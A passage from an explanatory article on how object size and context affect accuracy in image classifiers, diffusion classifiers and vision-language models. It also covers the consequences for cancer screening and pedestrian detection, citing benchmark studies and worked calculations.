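| CLIP, trained by OpenAI | 99.9% | 19–22% | 67.9% | 7–14% |
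| CLIP, trained on LAION | 100% | 18–20% | 91.8% | 0–5% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 16–19% | 94.0% | 1–2% |

If all four objects had equal influence, each would be the closest match 25% of the time. The naming scores for small objects may be too low, because unless the small objects were numbered in some visible order, a classifier had no way to determine which of the three to name. Scenes with only two objects avoid this problem, and in those the models still scored only 26% to 42% on the small object, compared with nearly 100% on the large one. Guessing among 72 objects would score 1.4%, so the models retain some information about the small object.

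The bias is weaker in real photographs. In COCO pictures, OpenAI's CLIP matched the image most closely to the largest object 43% of the time, and to each of the other three objects between 11% and 29% of the time.

Abbasi and colleagues argue that the image encoder favours larger objects because they cover more patches. In 8,000 scenes, the token that summarises the picture gave more attention to the large object than to the smaller ones. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because an object that gets more attention does not necessarily have more influence on the result.

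CLIP's text encoder gives most weight to the object mentioned first, a pattern linked to its training captions. When captions named four objects, the first was the closest match to the caption 50% of the time in OpenAI's model, and the fourth was 7% of the time. Two encoders trained only on text did not show this pattern. Abbasi and colleagues examined 200,000 captioned pictures from LAION, using one model to pick out the objects in each caption and another to measure their area in the picture. Most captions mentioned the largest object early. The weight on the first object also grew across five stages of a CLIP model's training, from 2 to 10 billion examples.

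They conclude that the image encoder's bias spreads to the text encoder during training. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Retraining CLIP on captions with the order of objects shuffled would test the claim directly.

A mathematical argument shows why training may not correct such omissions. CLIP learns by picking the right caption for a picture out of a batch. To match a photograph of a horse, a fence and a bucket, it may be enough to register the horse. Abbasi and colleagues consider an idealised case in which a picture has many independent features and unrelated captions have a similarity near 0. With b wrong captions in the comparison, the right one's share of the softmax approaches

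$$\frac{e}{e+b}$$

whether the encoders represent every feature or leave out a fixed number of them. Training therefore has almost no incentive to add the missing ones.

The two biases can combine. In another test, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one that replaced an object with something absent from the scene. When the correct caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the absent object, OpenAI's model was correct 99.6% of the time. When the largest object and the absent one came last in their captions, accuracy was 52.2%, close to guessing. The test rearranged the captions without resizing anything, so the drop does not measure the effect of object size alone.

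### How diffusion classifiers add up errors

Diffusion models are best known for generating pictures from text. They learn by predicting the random noise that researchers have added to a picture, with a text description as a guide. The same skill can be used for classification:

1. Add known noise to the picture.
2. Have the model predict the noise, with one candidate label as the description.
3. Square the prediction error at every position and add up the results.
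4. Repeat this at many noise levels and for every candidate label.
5. Choose the label with the smallest total error.

The third step gives large regions more weight. Suppose two descriptions of a table differ only in one small object: the right one mentions a spoon, and the wrong one a key. The difference between their total errors is

$$E_{\text{wrong}} - E_{\text{right}} = \sum_r A_r\,\delta_r$$

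where A is a region's share of the picture and δ is the extra error at each position in that region under the wrong description. The right description wins if the sum is positive. With invented numbers:

| Region | Share of picture | Extra error per position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | 2% | +0.100 | +0.0020 |
| Large fork | 40% | −0.006 | −0.0024 |
| Everything else | 58% | 0 | 0 |
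| Total | 100% | | −0.0004 |

The model responds strongly to the mistake about the spoon. But changing one word can slightly alter its predictions across the whole picture, and a tiny chance improvement across the fork is enough to make the wrong description score higher. If the spoon covered 4% of the picture, the right description would score higher. The calculation is similar to the one for the pooling threshold with averaged features.

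Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested a classifier built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. They compared it with a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder, so differences in how the models encode the descriptions should not explain the results. They tested both models on ComCO scenes in two conditions. In the aligned condition, the correct description named the largest object first, and the false one got that object wrong. In the conflict condition, the correct description named the largest object last, and the false one got a smaller object wrong.

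| Model | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 0.953 | 0.585 |
| CLIP | 0.997 | 0.768 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the diffusion classifier was only slightly better than chance in the conflict condition. A classifier based on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 fell from 0.756 to 0.482.

The conflict condition changes both the word order and the size of the object that the false description gets wrong. Fathi and colleagues argue that size is the main cause. The largest object's share of the error was nearly the same whether the correct description named it first or last. When the false description got a small object wrong, the large, correctly described object still had more total error than the small one. Both results concern where the error falls, but the study did not measure accuracy while varying size and word order separately.

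Backgrounds are also large regions, and changing them can lower accuracy. On photographs from 20 classes, changing the background's texture reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4% and CLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%. Removing the background reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81.3%, so it had apparently relied on the background to classify some of the original photographs correctly.

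### When context helps and when it hides a hazard

Using context is often the right choice. A blurred speck above a tennis court is probably a ball, and a person would use the court to identify it. When Bersch and colleagues placed intact objects on plain or random-noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points. Six representative models also identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

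Relying on context causes fairly few errors on ordinary photographs. Agarwal and colleagues found that backgrounds accounted for only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, while confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, accounted for 46.6%.

Context matters most when the target is hard to see. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to name the object in a marked part of a photograph. With a clear view, accuracy was about 80% for the original object or another of the same kind, and about 40% for replacements that fitted the scene less well. When moderate noise covered the marked part, accuracy fell to about 50% for the usual object and nearly to zero for every replacement, including those closely related to the scene. The models apparently guessed the usual object when noise hid the target. Small size is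 a different problem from noise, but it also removes the detail that would correct such a guess.

Bayes' rule shows why the same habit can raise accuracy and hide a hazard. Suppose a blurred shape on a railway track is either a plastic bag or a dog. The odds that it is a dog are

$$\frac{P(\text{dog} \mid \text{pixels})}{P(\text{bag} \mid \text{pixels})} = \frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{bag})} \times \frac{P(\text{pixels} \mid \text{dog})}{P(\text{pixels} \mid \text{bag})}$$

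The first ratio on the right comes from context and the second from the shape itself. If 199 of every 200 such shapes on the track are bags and the other is a dog, and a dog is five times as likely as a bag to look like this one, the odds of a dog are 5 to 199, or a 2.5% chance. A system that picks the more likely label will call every shape like this a bag, so it will be right 97.5% of the time but miss every dog.

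A larger, sharper image changes the result. If the shape looks 10,000 times more like a dog than a bag, the chance of a dog is 98% in the same context. Context therefore does the most harm when the target is both small and unexpected. Many hazards, such as a person on a motorway, are dangerous because they are in the wrong place, so they are also rare in training photographs of that place.

Removing context can help in these cases. In Merlo and colleagues' test, adding noise to everything except the target improved accuracy for the objects that fitted the scene worst, and the strongest noise helped most. The noise also marked the target's location, which may explain part of the gain. Some systems combine a close crop with the full picture to keep evidence from both the object and its surroundings.

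Context can cause false alarms as well as misses. *ORIC* (2025) describes a test of 18 vision-language models on objects in unexpected settings. The models overlooked objects that were present and reported expected ones that were absent. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse in an office but missed a train there.

An operator can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. If the railway system sounded an alarm whenever the chance of a dog exceeded 2%, it would catch the dogs it now labels as bags. For shapes like the one above, it would also sound about 40 false alarms for every dog.

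## How much accuracy falls as the object gets smaller

A distant dog differs from a nearby one in more than size. It is usually blurrier and more likely to be half hidden, and the picture has room for more other things. A test that simply compares pictures of near and distant dogs measures all these differences at once. Researchers have used three designs to find out how much accuracy falls with size, and in each of them something else can still vary along with size:

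| Design | What it holds constant | What can still vary along with size |
|---|---|---|
| Sort real photographs by the size of the target | nothing, but the pictures are real | class, blur, occlusion, clutter |
| Show the same object at several sizes in edited pictures | class, occlusion, usually background | fine detail, traces of editing |
| Ask people how a picture differs from typical ones of its class | class | any other difference they notice |

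The table includes class because some objects are small in almost every photograph. If a classifier does badly on sunglasses, the cause could be their size or their transparency. Editing the same object to different sizes avoids this problem, but shrinking an object also removes pixels, so its share of the image and its fine detail usually decrease together.

### Real photographs sorted by size

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues compared object size with classification accuracy across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured size as the average share of the picture that the object fills, which ranged from 1.5% for swimming trunks to 85.6% for spider webs. For accuracy, they used the best result that any competition entry from 2012 to 2014 had reached on each class. The correlation was only 0.14, which means that a linear relationship with size accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy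 between classes. In two harder tasks, where programs also had to draw boxes around objects, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.41, which correspond to about 16% of the variation.

The scoring partly explains the low figure for classification. An entry could list five labels for each picture and got full credit if any was correct, so a program could name both the van and the pedestrian. Classes also had little room to differ, because the best results averaged 94.6% and 121 classes had perfect scores.

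Comparing class averages can also hide an effect of object size that exists within every class. Suppose the ladybird is small in 80% of ladybird pictures and large in the other 20%, and a classifier gets 89% of the small ones and 99% of the large ones right. Its average for ladybirds is 91%. Suppose also that water bottles are harder to recognise but usually fill more of the frame. The bottle is large in 80% of their pictures, where accuracy is 93%, and small in the other 20%, where accuracy is 83%. The average for bottles is also 91%. The two averages are equal even though accuracy is ten points lower for small objects in both classes.

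The same can happen across a thousand classes. Let h be a class's accuracy on large objects, d the loss on small ones, and f the share of the class's pictures in which the object is small. The class average is then h − df. If h and f are unrelated, the correlation between a class's accuracy and its share of large objects is

$$\rho = \frac{d\,\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + d^2\sigma_f^2}}$$

where each σ is a standard deviation across classes. Suppose every class loses ten points on small objects, f varies by 10 percentage points and h by 7. The correlation is then 1/√50, or 0.14. These inputs are invented, but they show that a correlation this low is compatible with a substantial loss.

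Classes also vary in difficulty for reasons other than how much of the picture the object fills. Russakovsky and colleagues matched groups of classes so that the objects filled about 31.6% of the picture on average in each group. Accuracy was still higher for things that are large in real life, such as lions and schooners (97.0%), than for medium-sized and smaller things (just under 94%).

Size stood out more when the same team examined individual mistakes. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, and a person who had practised on 500 other pictures each labelled the same 1,500 test pictures. About 22 of GoogLeNet's errors, roughly a fifth, involved a very small or thin target, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. None of the person's errors did. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute this to the person's use of context, since a few barely visible feathers near a hand are probably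 a quill. GoogLeNet is now outdated, but the comparison shows that a person could recognise most of these targets.

Sorting individual pictures instead of classes gives a clearer result. Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, used ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Unmodified CLIP, in its ViT-L/14 version, labelled 75.15% of all 12,419 photographs correctly. On the 2,334 whose target fills at most 20% of the picture, it scored 64.78%. It must therefore have scored about 77.6% on the rest, so the gap is 13 points. The same subtraction works for two smaller CLIP models and for CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird:

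| CLIP model | ImageNet-S, larger targets | ImageNet-S, smaller targets | Birds, larger | Birds, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.1% | 52.8% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.1% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 77.6% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 62.2% |

Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised accuracy on ImageNet-S by about 12 points for both groups, so the gap hardly changed.

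For birds the gap is only one to three points, and for the two larger models it is small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that every label on the list is a bird, so a wide stretch of sea can make CLIP favour one seabird over another but cannot lead it to answer "seashore", as it can on ImageNet-S. Saranrittichai and colleagues show a picture of a canoe on open water for which labels related to water scored higher than "canoe" until they cropped it. Another possible reason is that the smaller ImageNet-S targets belong to harder classes, in which case the 13 points overstate the effect of size.

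A limit of 20% is also high. A square target that covers 20% of a 224 × 224 input is 100 pixels wide, while the woman at the kerb is about eight pixels wide. The "smaller" group probably contains few targets as small as a distant pedestrian, so its average is a poor guide to accuracy on them.

### The same object at many sizes

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) introduced SI-Score, a test made by pasting objects onto photographs of nature. They took 614 objects in 62 classes from Open Images, leaving out any that were partly hidden, and discarded backgrounds with a prominent person or animal. To test size, they placed each object upright in the centre of two backgrounds and varied its area from 1% to 100% of the image in steps of one percentage point.

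This should give 614 × 2 × 100 = 122,800 pictures, but the set has 92,884 because the researchers kept only those with at least 95% of the object inside the frame. As objects are enlarged, long, thin ones run over the edge sooner than compact ones, so the mix of objects is probably slightly different at the largest sizes than at the smallest. This matters less for comparing two models, since both are tested on the same pictures.

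In *SI-SCORE*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differ in normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. BatchNorm adjusts these numbers using statistics from many training pictures at a time, while GroupNorm uses only the picture being processed. The GroupNorm version was more accurate on smaller objects, and the BatchNorm version was more accurate on objects that filled at least about 40% of the image. Yung and colleagues point out that objects in front of a self-driving car typically fill less than 40% of the view, which would favour GroupNorm. They tested only networks trained on ImageNet and left open whether the difference persists with larger networks and more data.

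More training data reduced the effect of object size. Djolonga and colleagues trained networks on between 1.3 and 13 million pictures before adapting them to ImageNet's labels. To measure how steeply accuracy fell regardless of how good a network was overall, they divided its accuracy at each object size by its best accuracy at any size. The drop became less steep as the training set grew, most of all for objects filling 10% to 20% of the image, and the larger of two networks gained more than the smaller. Accuracy still fell for smaller objects, but the result suggests that some of the loss comes from the training data, which fits the digit experiment, where smaller targets took more pictures to learn.

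Pasted objects can look out of place, and Yung and colleagues advise using SI-Score to compare models, not to measure absolute accuracy. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to make the edits less visible. They removed an animal from an ImageNet photograph, filled the hole, put the animal back so that its pixels made up 10%, 8% or 5% of the picture, and used a diffusion model to blend it into the scene. They kept the original background, so the animal did not end up in an unlikely place. The whole test, which also covers edits to background, position and angle, has 47,872 pictures made from 4,352 originals.

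| Model | Accuracy on the originals | Points lost at 10% | Points lost at 8% | Points lost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 7.3 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 95.4% | 4.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 96.4% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| CLIP without extra training | 80.0% | 12.7 | 15.8 | 25.3 |

Accuracy falls faster as the object gets smaller. ResNet-50 lost about three more points when the animal shrank from 10% of the picture to 8%, and another 11 when it shrank to 5%. Seven models of moderate size lost an average of 18.3 points at 5%. Li and colleagues say people can still recognise the animals at that size.

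Part of the loss comes from the editing. When Li and colleagues ran photographs through the diffusion model without deliberately changing anything, ResNet-50 lost 2.0 points, ConvNeXt-B 0.7 and CLIP 4.9. Editing therefore doesn't explain most of the loss at the 5% size. ResNet-50's total loss rose from 21.3 to 26.5 points when the small animal was placed at random instead of in its original position.

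Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures could lose different amounts as the object got smaller. One ResNet-50 was trained on pictures repainted in artistic styles, which was meant to make it rely more on shape than texture. It was about as accurate as the standard one on the originals but lost 24.2 points at 5%. A version trained with a set of standard image alterations lost 17.5 points. Training a network to resist adversarial noise, tiny changes designed to fool it, made things worse, as that network started at 82.0% and lost 25.5 points.

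Absolute accuracy figures from these tests are hard to apply to other pictures. ResNet-50 scored about 71% on ImageNet-E with animals at 5% of the image, but little more than half that in Fatima and colleagues' test with objects at 6% on their own backgrounds. For ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues used only animals, blended them carefully into the image, and measured size by the animal's own pixels instead of a bounding box. An accuracy figure for objects at 5% of the image therefore means little without a description of the test. In both tests, however, accuracy fell steeply while objects were still far larger in the frame than the dog on the railway track.

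### Asking people what makes a picture different

Editing can also miss conditions found in real photographs, where an object may be small because the photographer was far away, and poor light or a fence may also obscure it. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set with three typical pictures of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 possible differences applied, such as pose, colour, background, darkness or a person blocking the view.

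Annotators ticked "smaller", meaning that the object takes up only a small part of the scene, for 2,866 pictures (5.7%). They also ticked pose for about 80% of all pictures and background for about 71%, so a picture marked "smaller" usually differed in other ways too. The researchers therefore chose one main difference for each picture, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written description. "Smaller" was the main difference for 1,449 pictures.

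They then calculated an error ratio for each kind of difference:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on pictures with that difference}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a classifier gets pictures with that difference wrong no more often than pictures overall. The ResNet-50s that the team trained had ratios of around 1.5 for "smaller". At a ratio of 1.5, a classifier that gets 20% of all pictures wrong would get 30% of the "smaller" ones wrong.

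For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy overall, "smaller" was the sixth-worst of the 16 differences. Unusual texture, another object in the way, and an unusual breed or type within the class were worse, all with ratios slightly above 2. Across 209 models of many designs, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each kind of difference well, so better models also did better on small objects, though pictures with a small object remained harder than average.

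Random cropping during training may be one reason classifiers do worse on small objects. In the same experiments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues varied the minimum size of the piece that the software could cut from each training picture and enlarge. Allowing smaller pieces made ResNet-50 better at recognizing unusual poses and partly visible objects but worse at small ones. This fits Touvron and colleagues' finding that random cropping enlarges objects in training.

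One person marked each picture by eye, so a mark of "smaller" does not correspond to a particular share of the image. The three typical pictures used for comparison were the ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence, so "smaller" means smaller than in pictures that are easy for a network to classify. Wrong labels in ImageNet were also more common for the kinds of difference on which models did badly. Some apparent errors on small objects may therefore be correct answers, for instance when the official label names another object in the scene.

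### Vision-language models that answer questions

Models that answer questions about a picture in words are now more common than classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A user can ask them about the small object directly, instead of getting one label for either the van or the woman, but the object's size still affects their accuracy.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven such models, all from 2023. They used two sets of questions about real photographs. GQA asks about objects and TextVQA about writing, such as the words on a sign. The researchers sorted each set into five equal groups by the size of the area that holds the answer. In GQA, this area took up less than 3% of the image in the lowest group and about half or more in the highest. In TextVQA, it took up less than 0.2% in the lowest group and at least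 1.4% in the highest. Three of the models had these gaps in accuracy between groups:

| Model | Gap on GQA | Gap on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 16.7 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-4V | 7.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 6.4 points | 3.3 points |

All seven models did worse on smaller targets. The photographs with small targets were also more cluttered, as expected from this design. In TextVQA, they contained about 15 other pieces of text on average, compared with about eight in those with the largest targets.

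To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues had five of the models read numbers of three, five or seven digits on a plain white picture. They varied four things:

- Quality, the number of pixels used to draw the digits. They shrank a sharp number and enlarged it again, which left it the same size but blurrier.
- Size. They enlarged a number drawn with few pixels, which made it bigger without adding detail.
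- Distractors, meaning other numbers in the picture.
- Position in the picture.

Accuracy rose steeply with the font size at which the digits were drawn, up to about 8 pixels, then levelled off. The threshold was the same for all five models, and was roughly the size at which the researchers themselves began to find the digits readable. Below that size, the information needed to identify the digits is probably missing from the picture, so no model could be expected to recover it.

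With quality held constant at that limit, BLIP-2 and two other models read numbers better when the digits appeared larger, and the effect was stronger for numbers with more digits. Vankadaru and DuTell, however, found that enlarging unexpected objects did not help. This may be because their objects were already large enough to recognise, while these digits were only just readable.

Size had little effect on two models. LLaVA-1.5 was fairly steady, and Qwen-VL-Chat read the smallest numbers about as well as the largest. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen-VL-Chat could read small print because it had trained on about 25 million examples involving text, including artificial text in dozens of fonts. If so, training can nearly remove the effect of size for one type of target. The benefit did not fully carry over to real photographs, where Qwen-VL-Chat also did worse on smaller targets. Blur and clutter,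 which the white pictures lacked, may explain the difference.

The journal version, *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (2026), confirms that quality, size and distractors each affect accuracy separately. It also reports that moving an object by a few pixels can drastically reduce accuracy. Azulay and Weiss found the same sensitivity in older classifiers. An accuracy figure for a given size is therefore an average over positions, and accuracy is much lower at some positions than at others.

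A model can fail on a small object either by not finding it or by finding it without making out the details. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) measured the difficulty that several widely used models have with small objects and investigated which of the two failures explains it. The distinction matters in practice because giving the object more pixels will not help if the model never looks in the right place.

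A more recent paper, *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests models that were current in early 2026 on 18,204 multiple-choice questions about driving, aerial and underwater pictures. Every target has an area of at most 1,024 pixels, COCO's limit for small objects, which is less than 0.02% of the image in the largest driving pictures. The tasks include identifying the kinds of small object in a picture, counting them and locating one. Guessing would score 25%.

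OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first of 15 models with 58.97%, and people scored 82.50%. InternVL3.5-14B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 58.65%. The gap between GPT-5.2 and people depended heavily on the question, as the driving pictures show:

| Task, driving pictures | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object's category | 61.1% | 90.5% |
| Locate an object | 46.1% | 100% |
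| Count all small objects | 61.9% | 76.2% |
| Count objects of one named kind | 86.8% | 81.0% |

The model was 29 points behind on recognising the category, the task closest to what a classifier does. Counting is hard for people too, so the counting scores partly reflect difficulties other than object size. Two models with only 3 billion parameters located objects correctly nearly 90% of the time, twice as often as GPT-5.2, which suggests that training for a particular task can matter more than general ability.

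The human scores are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 1/21 for driving and 1/25 for aerial pictures, which suggests that people answered only a couple of dozen questions of each type, while the models answered hundreds. With 21 questions, one more mistake lowers a score by almost five points. An error of that size could explain the difference in counting objects of one kind, but the gap in recognising categories is too wide.

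SOUBench, a test by Han and colleagues, has no questions about large objects, so its results show that these models did poorly on small targets but not how much of that was due to size. Asking the same questions about enlarged copies of the targets would give a direct comparison.

Larger models did somewhat better. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 beat the 1-billion version by about four points on driving and underwater pictures and seven on aerial ones, although the 4-billion version did worse than the smallest on driving. Han and colleagues also gave a 2-billion-parameter model extra training on 11,226 questions about small objects, which raised its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points. That is far less than Qwen-VL-Chat's steady reading of small digits might suggest, but the extra training set was tiny by comparison, so the result does not rule out larger gains from more data.

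## Small targets in medical, driving and security systems

Systems that look for tumours, pedestrians or guns mostly use one of two designs instead of putting a single label on the whole image. Some are detectors, which locate individual objects. Others cut a very large image into pieces, classify each piece and combine the results. Larger objects elsewhere in the image affect both designs less than they affect an ordinary classifier, but both can still miss small targets because detail is lost or because they were trained on larger ones.

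### Breast cancer in lymph nodes

Breast cancer that spreads usually reaches the sentinel lymph nodes first. Surgeons remove these nodes, and pathologists search thin slices of them for clusters of cancer cells, which they classify by width. The pixel widths below use the resolution of one scanner, about 0.24 thousandths of a millimetre per pixel. The last column assumes that software shrinks a 20 mm wide scan to 224 pixels across.

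| Type | Width | Pixels across in the scan | Pixels across after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastasis | over 2 mm | over 8,200 | over 22 |
| Micrometastasis | 0.2 to 2 mm | 820 to 8,200 | 2 to 22 |
| Isolated tumour cells | up to 0.2 mm | up to 820 | up to 2 |

A micrometastasis therefore has plenty of pixels in the scan, but its object-to-image ratio can be as low as 0.01%.

CAMELYON16 was a competition for programs that find lymph node metastases. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) describes how the organisers collected 399 slides, each from a different patient, at two Dutch hospitals. They gave the competing teams 270 slides for training and kept 129 for the test, 49 of which contained metastases. To create the answer key, students outlined the metastases and a pathologist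 checked every slide. For difficult slides, and for all slides that appeared free of cancer, they also used a stain that picks out tumour cells. This made the answer key more reliable for small targets than one based on ordinary slides alone.

Twenty-three teams submitted 32 programs for two tasks. The detection task was to list the location of every metastasis, and the classification task was to give each slide a score for the presence of cancer. The same program won both. It used GoogLeNet, whose standard input is 224 × 224 pixels, so it had to examine each slide in pieces.

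The organisers compared slide scores by AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate. AUC equals the chance that a random slide with cancer gets a higher score than a random slide without, so guessing gives 0.5. The winning entry reached 0.994. Eleven pathologists, who went through the 129 slides in about two hours, averaged 0.810.

Both size groups share the same cancer-free slides, so the overall AUC is a weighted average, where f is the share of cancer slides with a macrometastasis:

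$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = f \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{macro}} + (1-f) \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{micro}}$$

The pathologists averaged 0.964 for macrometastases and 0.685 for micrometastases. Their recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, was 92.9% for macrometastases, 38.3% for micrometastases and 62.8% overall, which implies that about 22 of the 49 slides had a macrometastasis. The organisers had deliberately included many micrometastases, so the overall figures don't carry over to a hospital with a different mix. If 80% of the cancer slides had contained a macrometastasis, the same two rates would have given an overall recall of 82%.

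The top programs matched the best pathologists on macrometastases, and one had a perfect AUC. On micrometastases, ten programs beat the best pathologist, with AUCs from 0.812 to 0.997 and an average of 0.885. At that average, a slide with a micrometastasis scores below a cancer-free slide in about one in nine comparisons. A hospital can't work out from an AUC how many micrometastases a program would miss, because that depends on the score at which the program raises an alert.

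CAMELYON16 also left out slides that contained only isolated tumour cells, the smallest targets. A later trial at the University Medical Center Utrecht included them. van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, enrolled 190 consecutive specimens, each with about nine slides. The commercial program they tested outlines suspicious areas, so it works as a detector. The reference standard was the pathologist's final conclusion, which in 154 specimens drew on the special stain. On its own, the program had these results:

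| Target | Found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastases | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80.5–100% |
| Micrometastases | 23 of 24 | 95.8% | 78.9–99.9% |
| Isolated tumour cells | 8 of 18 | 44.4% | 21.5–69.2% |

The one micrometastasis the classifier missed was in tissue that the surgeon's instruments had burned. The tumour cells were visible only on a neighbouring, stained slice, so a higher-resolution image of the original slice would not have helped.

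The program achieved this recall by outlining many areas. Pathologists reviewed about ten outlines per slide, or roughly 95 per specimen, most of them coloured to show low suspicion. Many surrounded blood vessels or other harmless tissue, which the pathologists could easily dismiss. Because the recall figures include low-suspicion outlines as successes, they apply to a program used with a pathologist, not one making the diagnosis alone.

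Recall was lowest for isolated tumour cells, the targets that matter least to treatment. Patients with these cells generally need no further treatment unless they had chemotherapy or a similar therapy before surgery. Five of the 18 cases involved such therapy, and the program, alone or with a pathologist, found four of them.

Whole-image classifiers can also find small metastases if they are trained with enough data and computing power. *Identification of nodal micrometastasis in colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a model trained on a supercomputer with 1,963 slides, each labelled only as positive or negative. On 1,000 test slides, its AUC was 0.9993 for macrometastases and 0.9956 for micrometastases. Pawlowski and colleagues' networks had difficulty with small areas of cancer, but they were trained on far fewer separate tumours. Most of the colorectal slides held more than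 one lymph node, so some may have contained several metastases for the model to find.

### Mammograms and lung scans

Mammography programs often score the whole breast and also mark suspicious regions. A program can correctly give a breast a high score even though it missed a small tumour, because it reacted to harmless tissue elsewhere. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) therefore graded a commercial program on 1,200 British mammograms both by breast and by lesion. The grading by lesion took into account where the program placed its marks.

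The cancers that programs miss tend to be smaller than those that people miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compares cancers that only people found with cancers that only a program found. The program's misses had a median size of 9.0 mm, with the middle half between 6.5 and 12.0 mm, while the people's misses had a median of 21.0 mm. The program had usually assigned some suspicion to the cancers it missed. Some were just below the threshold for calling the woman back, and a lower threshold would have caught those.

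This comparison covers only cancers that the program found and the readers missed, or the reverse, so it can't give recall by size.

*A Systematic Review*, a 2025 survey of programs for chest X-rays, lists one detector that found 79% of lung nodules (small growths that may be early cancers) overall, but only 50% of those under 1 cm. The detector also made about three false alarms per image.

CT scans show the chest in thin slices, so ribs and blood vessels hide less. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (2025) compares four detectors on CT scans and reports results separately for nodules under 10 mm and larger ones. Three of the detectors found significantly more of the smaller nodules than people did, while the fourth did worse than people at every size. Recall was higher for larger nodules.

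When the scanner used an ultra-low dose of radiation, which makes images noisier, the three better detectors lost 7 to 12 percentage points of recall. Recall varied less with dose for larger nodules. A hospital that lowers the dose to protect patients can't assume that recall measured at the standard dose still applies, particularly for small nodules.

### Pedestrians and braking distance

In driving, a small target is often a distant one, and its distance determines how much time the car has to stop. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of road scenes that includes thermal images, cites US rules that require a car travelling at 100 km/h to detect a pedestrian at least 50 metres away. At 50 metres, a child one metre tall is 16.5 pixels tall in images from one of the two camera types and 23.3 in images from the other. An adult is about 29 pixels tall in the first type, and more than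 35% of the people labelled in the dataset are that many pixels tall or fewer.

If d is the distance at which the detector first reports the pedestrian, v the car's speed and a its deceleration, the time left before the car must brake at full force is

$$t = \frac{d - v^2/(2a)}{v}$$

The following figures assume a distance of 50 metres and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road:

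| Speed | Time to reach the pedestrian without braking | Braking distance | Time left before full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 3.6 s | 12 m | 2.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 2.3 s | 31 m | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 48 m | 0.06 s |

A camera that records 30 frames per second captures about two frames in 0.06 seconds. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 40 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h would hit them at about 41 km/h even if it started braking immediately. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car would need 77 metres to stop, so detection at 50 metres would be too late.

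Small computers on vehicles often run small models that take low-resolution images, which leaves distant people with even fewer pixels. *RAMS* (2026) describes a system that switches between three detectors depending on the available computing power. The test used 1,500 images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, containing 1,216 pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. KITTI images are about 1,240 pixels wide, so a person 60 pixels tall shrinks to about 15 pixels when the image is scaled to 320 pixels wide.

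| Input size | Height of that person in the input | Recall | Share of boxes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 15 pixels | 24.2% | 61.9% |
| 416 pixels | 20 pixels | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| 640 pixels | 31 pixels | 59.0% | 33.7% |

Recall more than doubled from the smallest input to the largest, but not only because of the extra pixels. The detectors with larger inputs were also larger models and drew many more boxes. The figures imply about 180 false boxes for the smallest detector and 1,400 for the largest, so some of the added recall may come from drawing more boxes. The table also averages over people at all distances, so recall for the most distant people is probably lower than the table shows.

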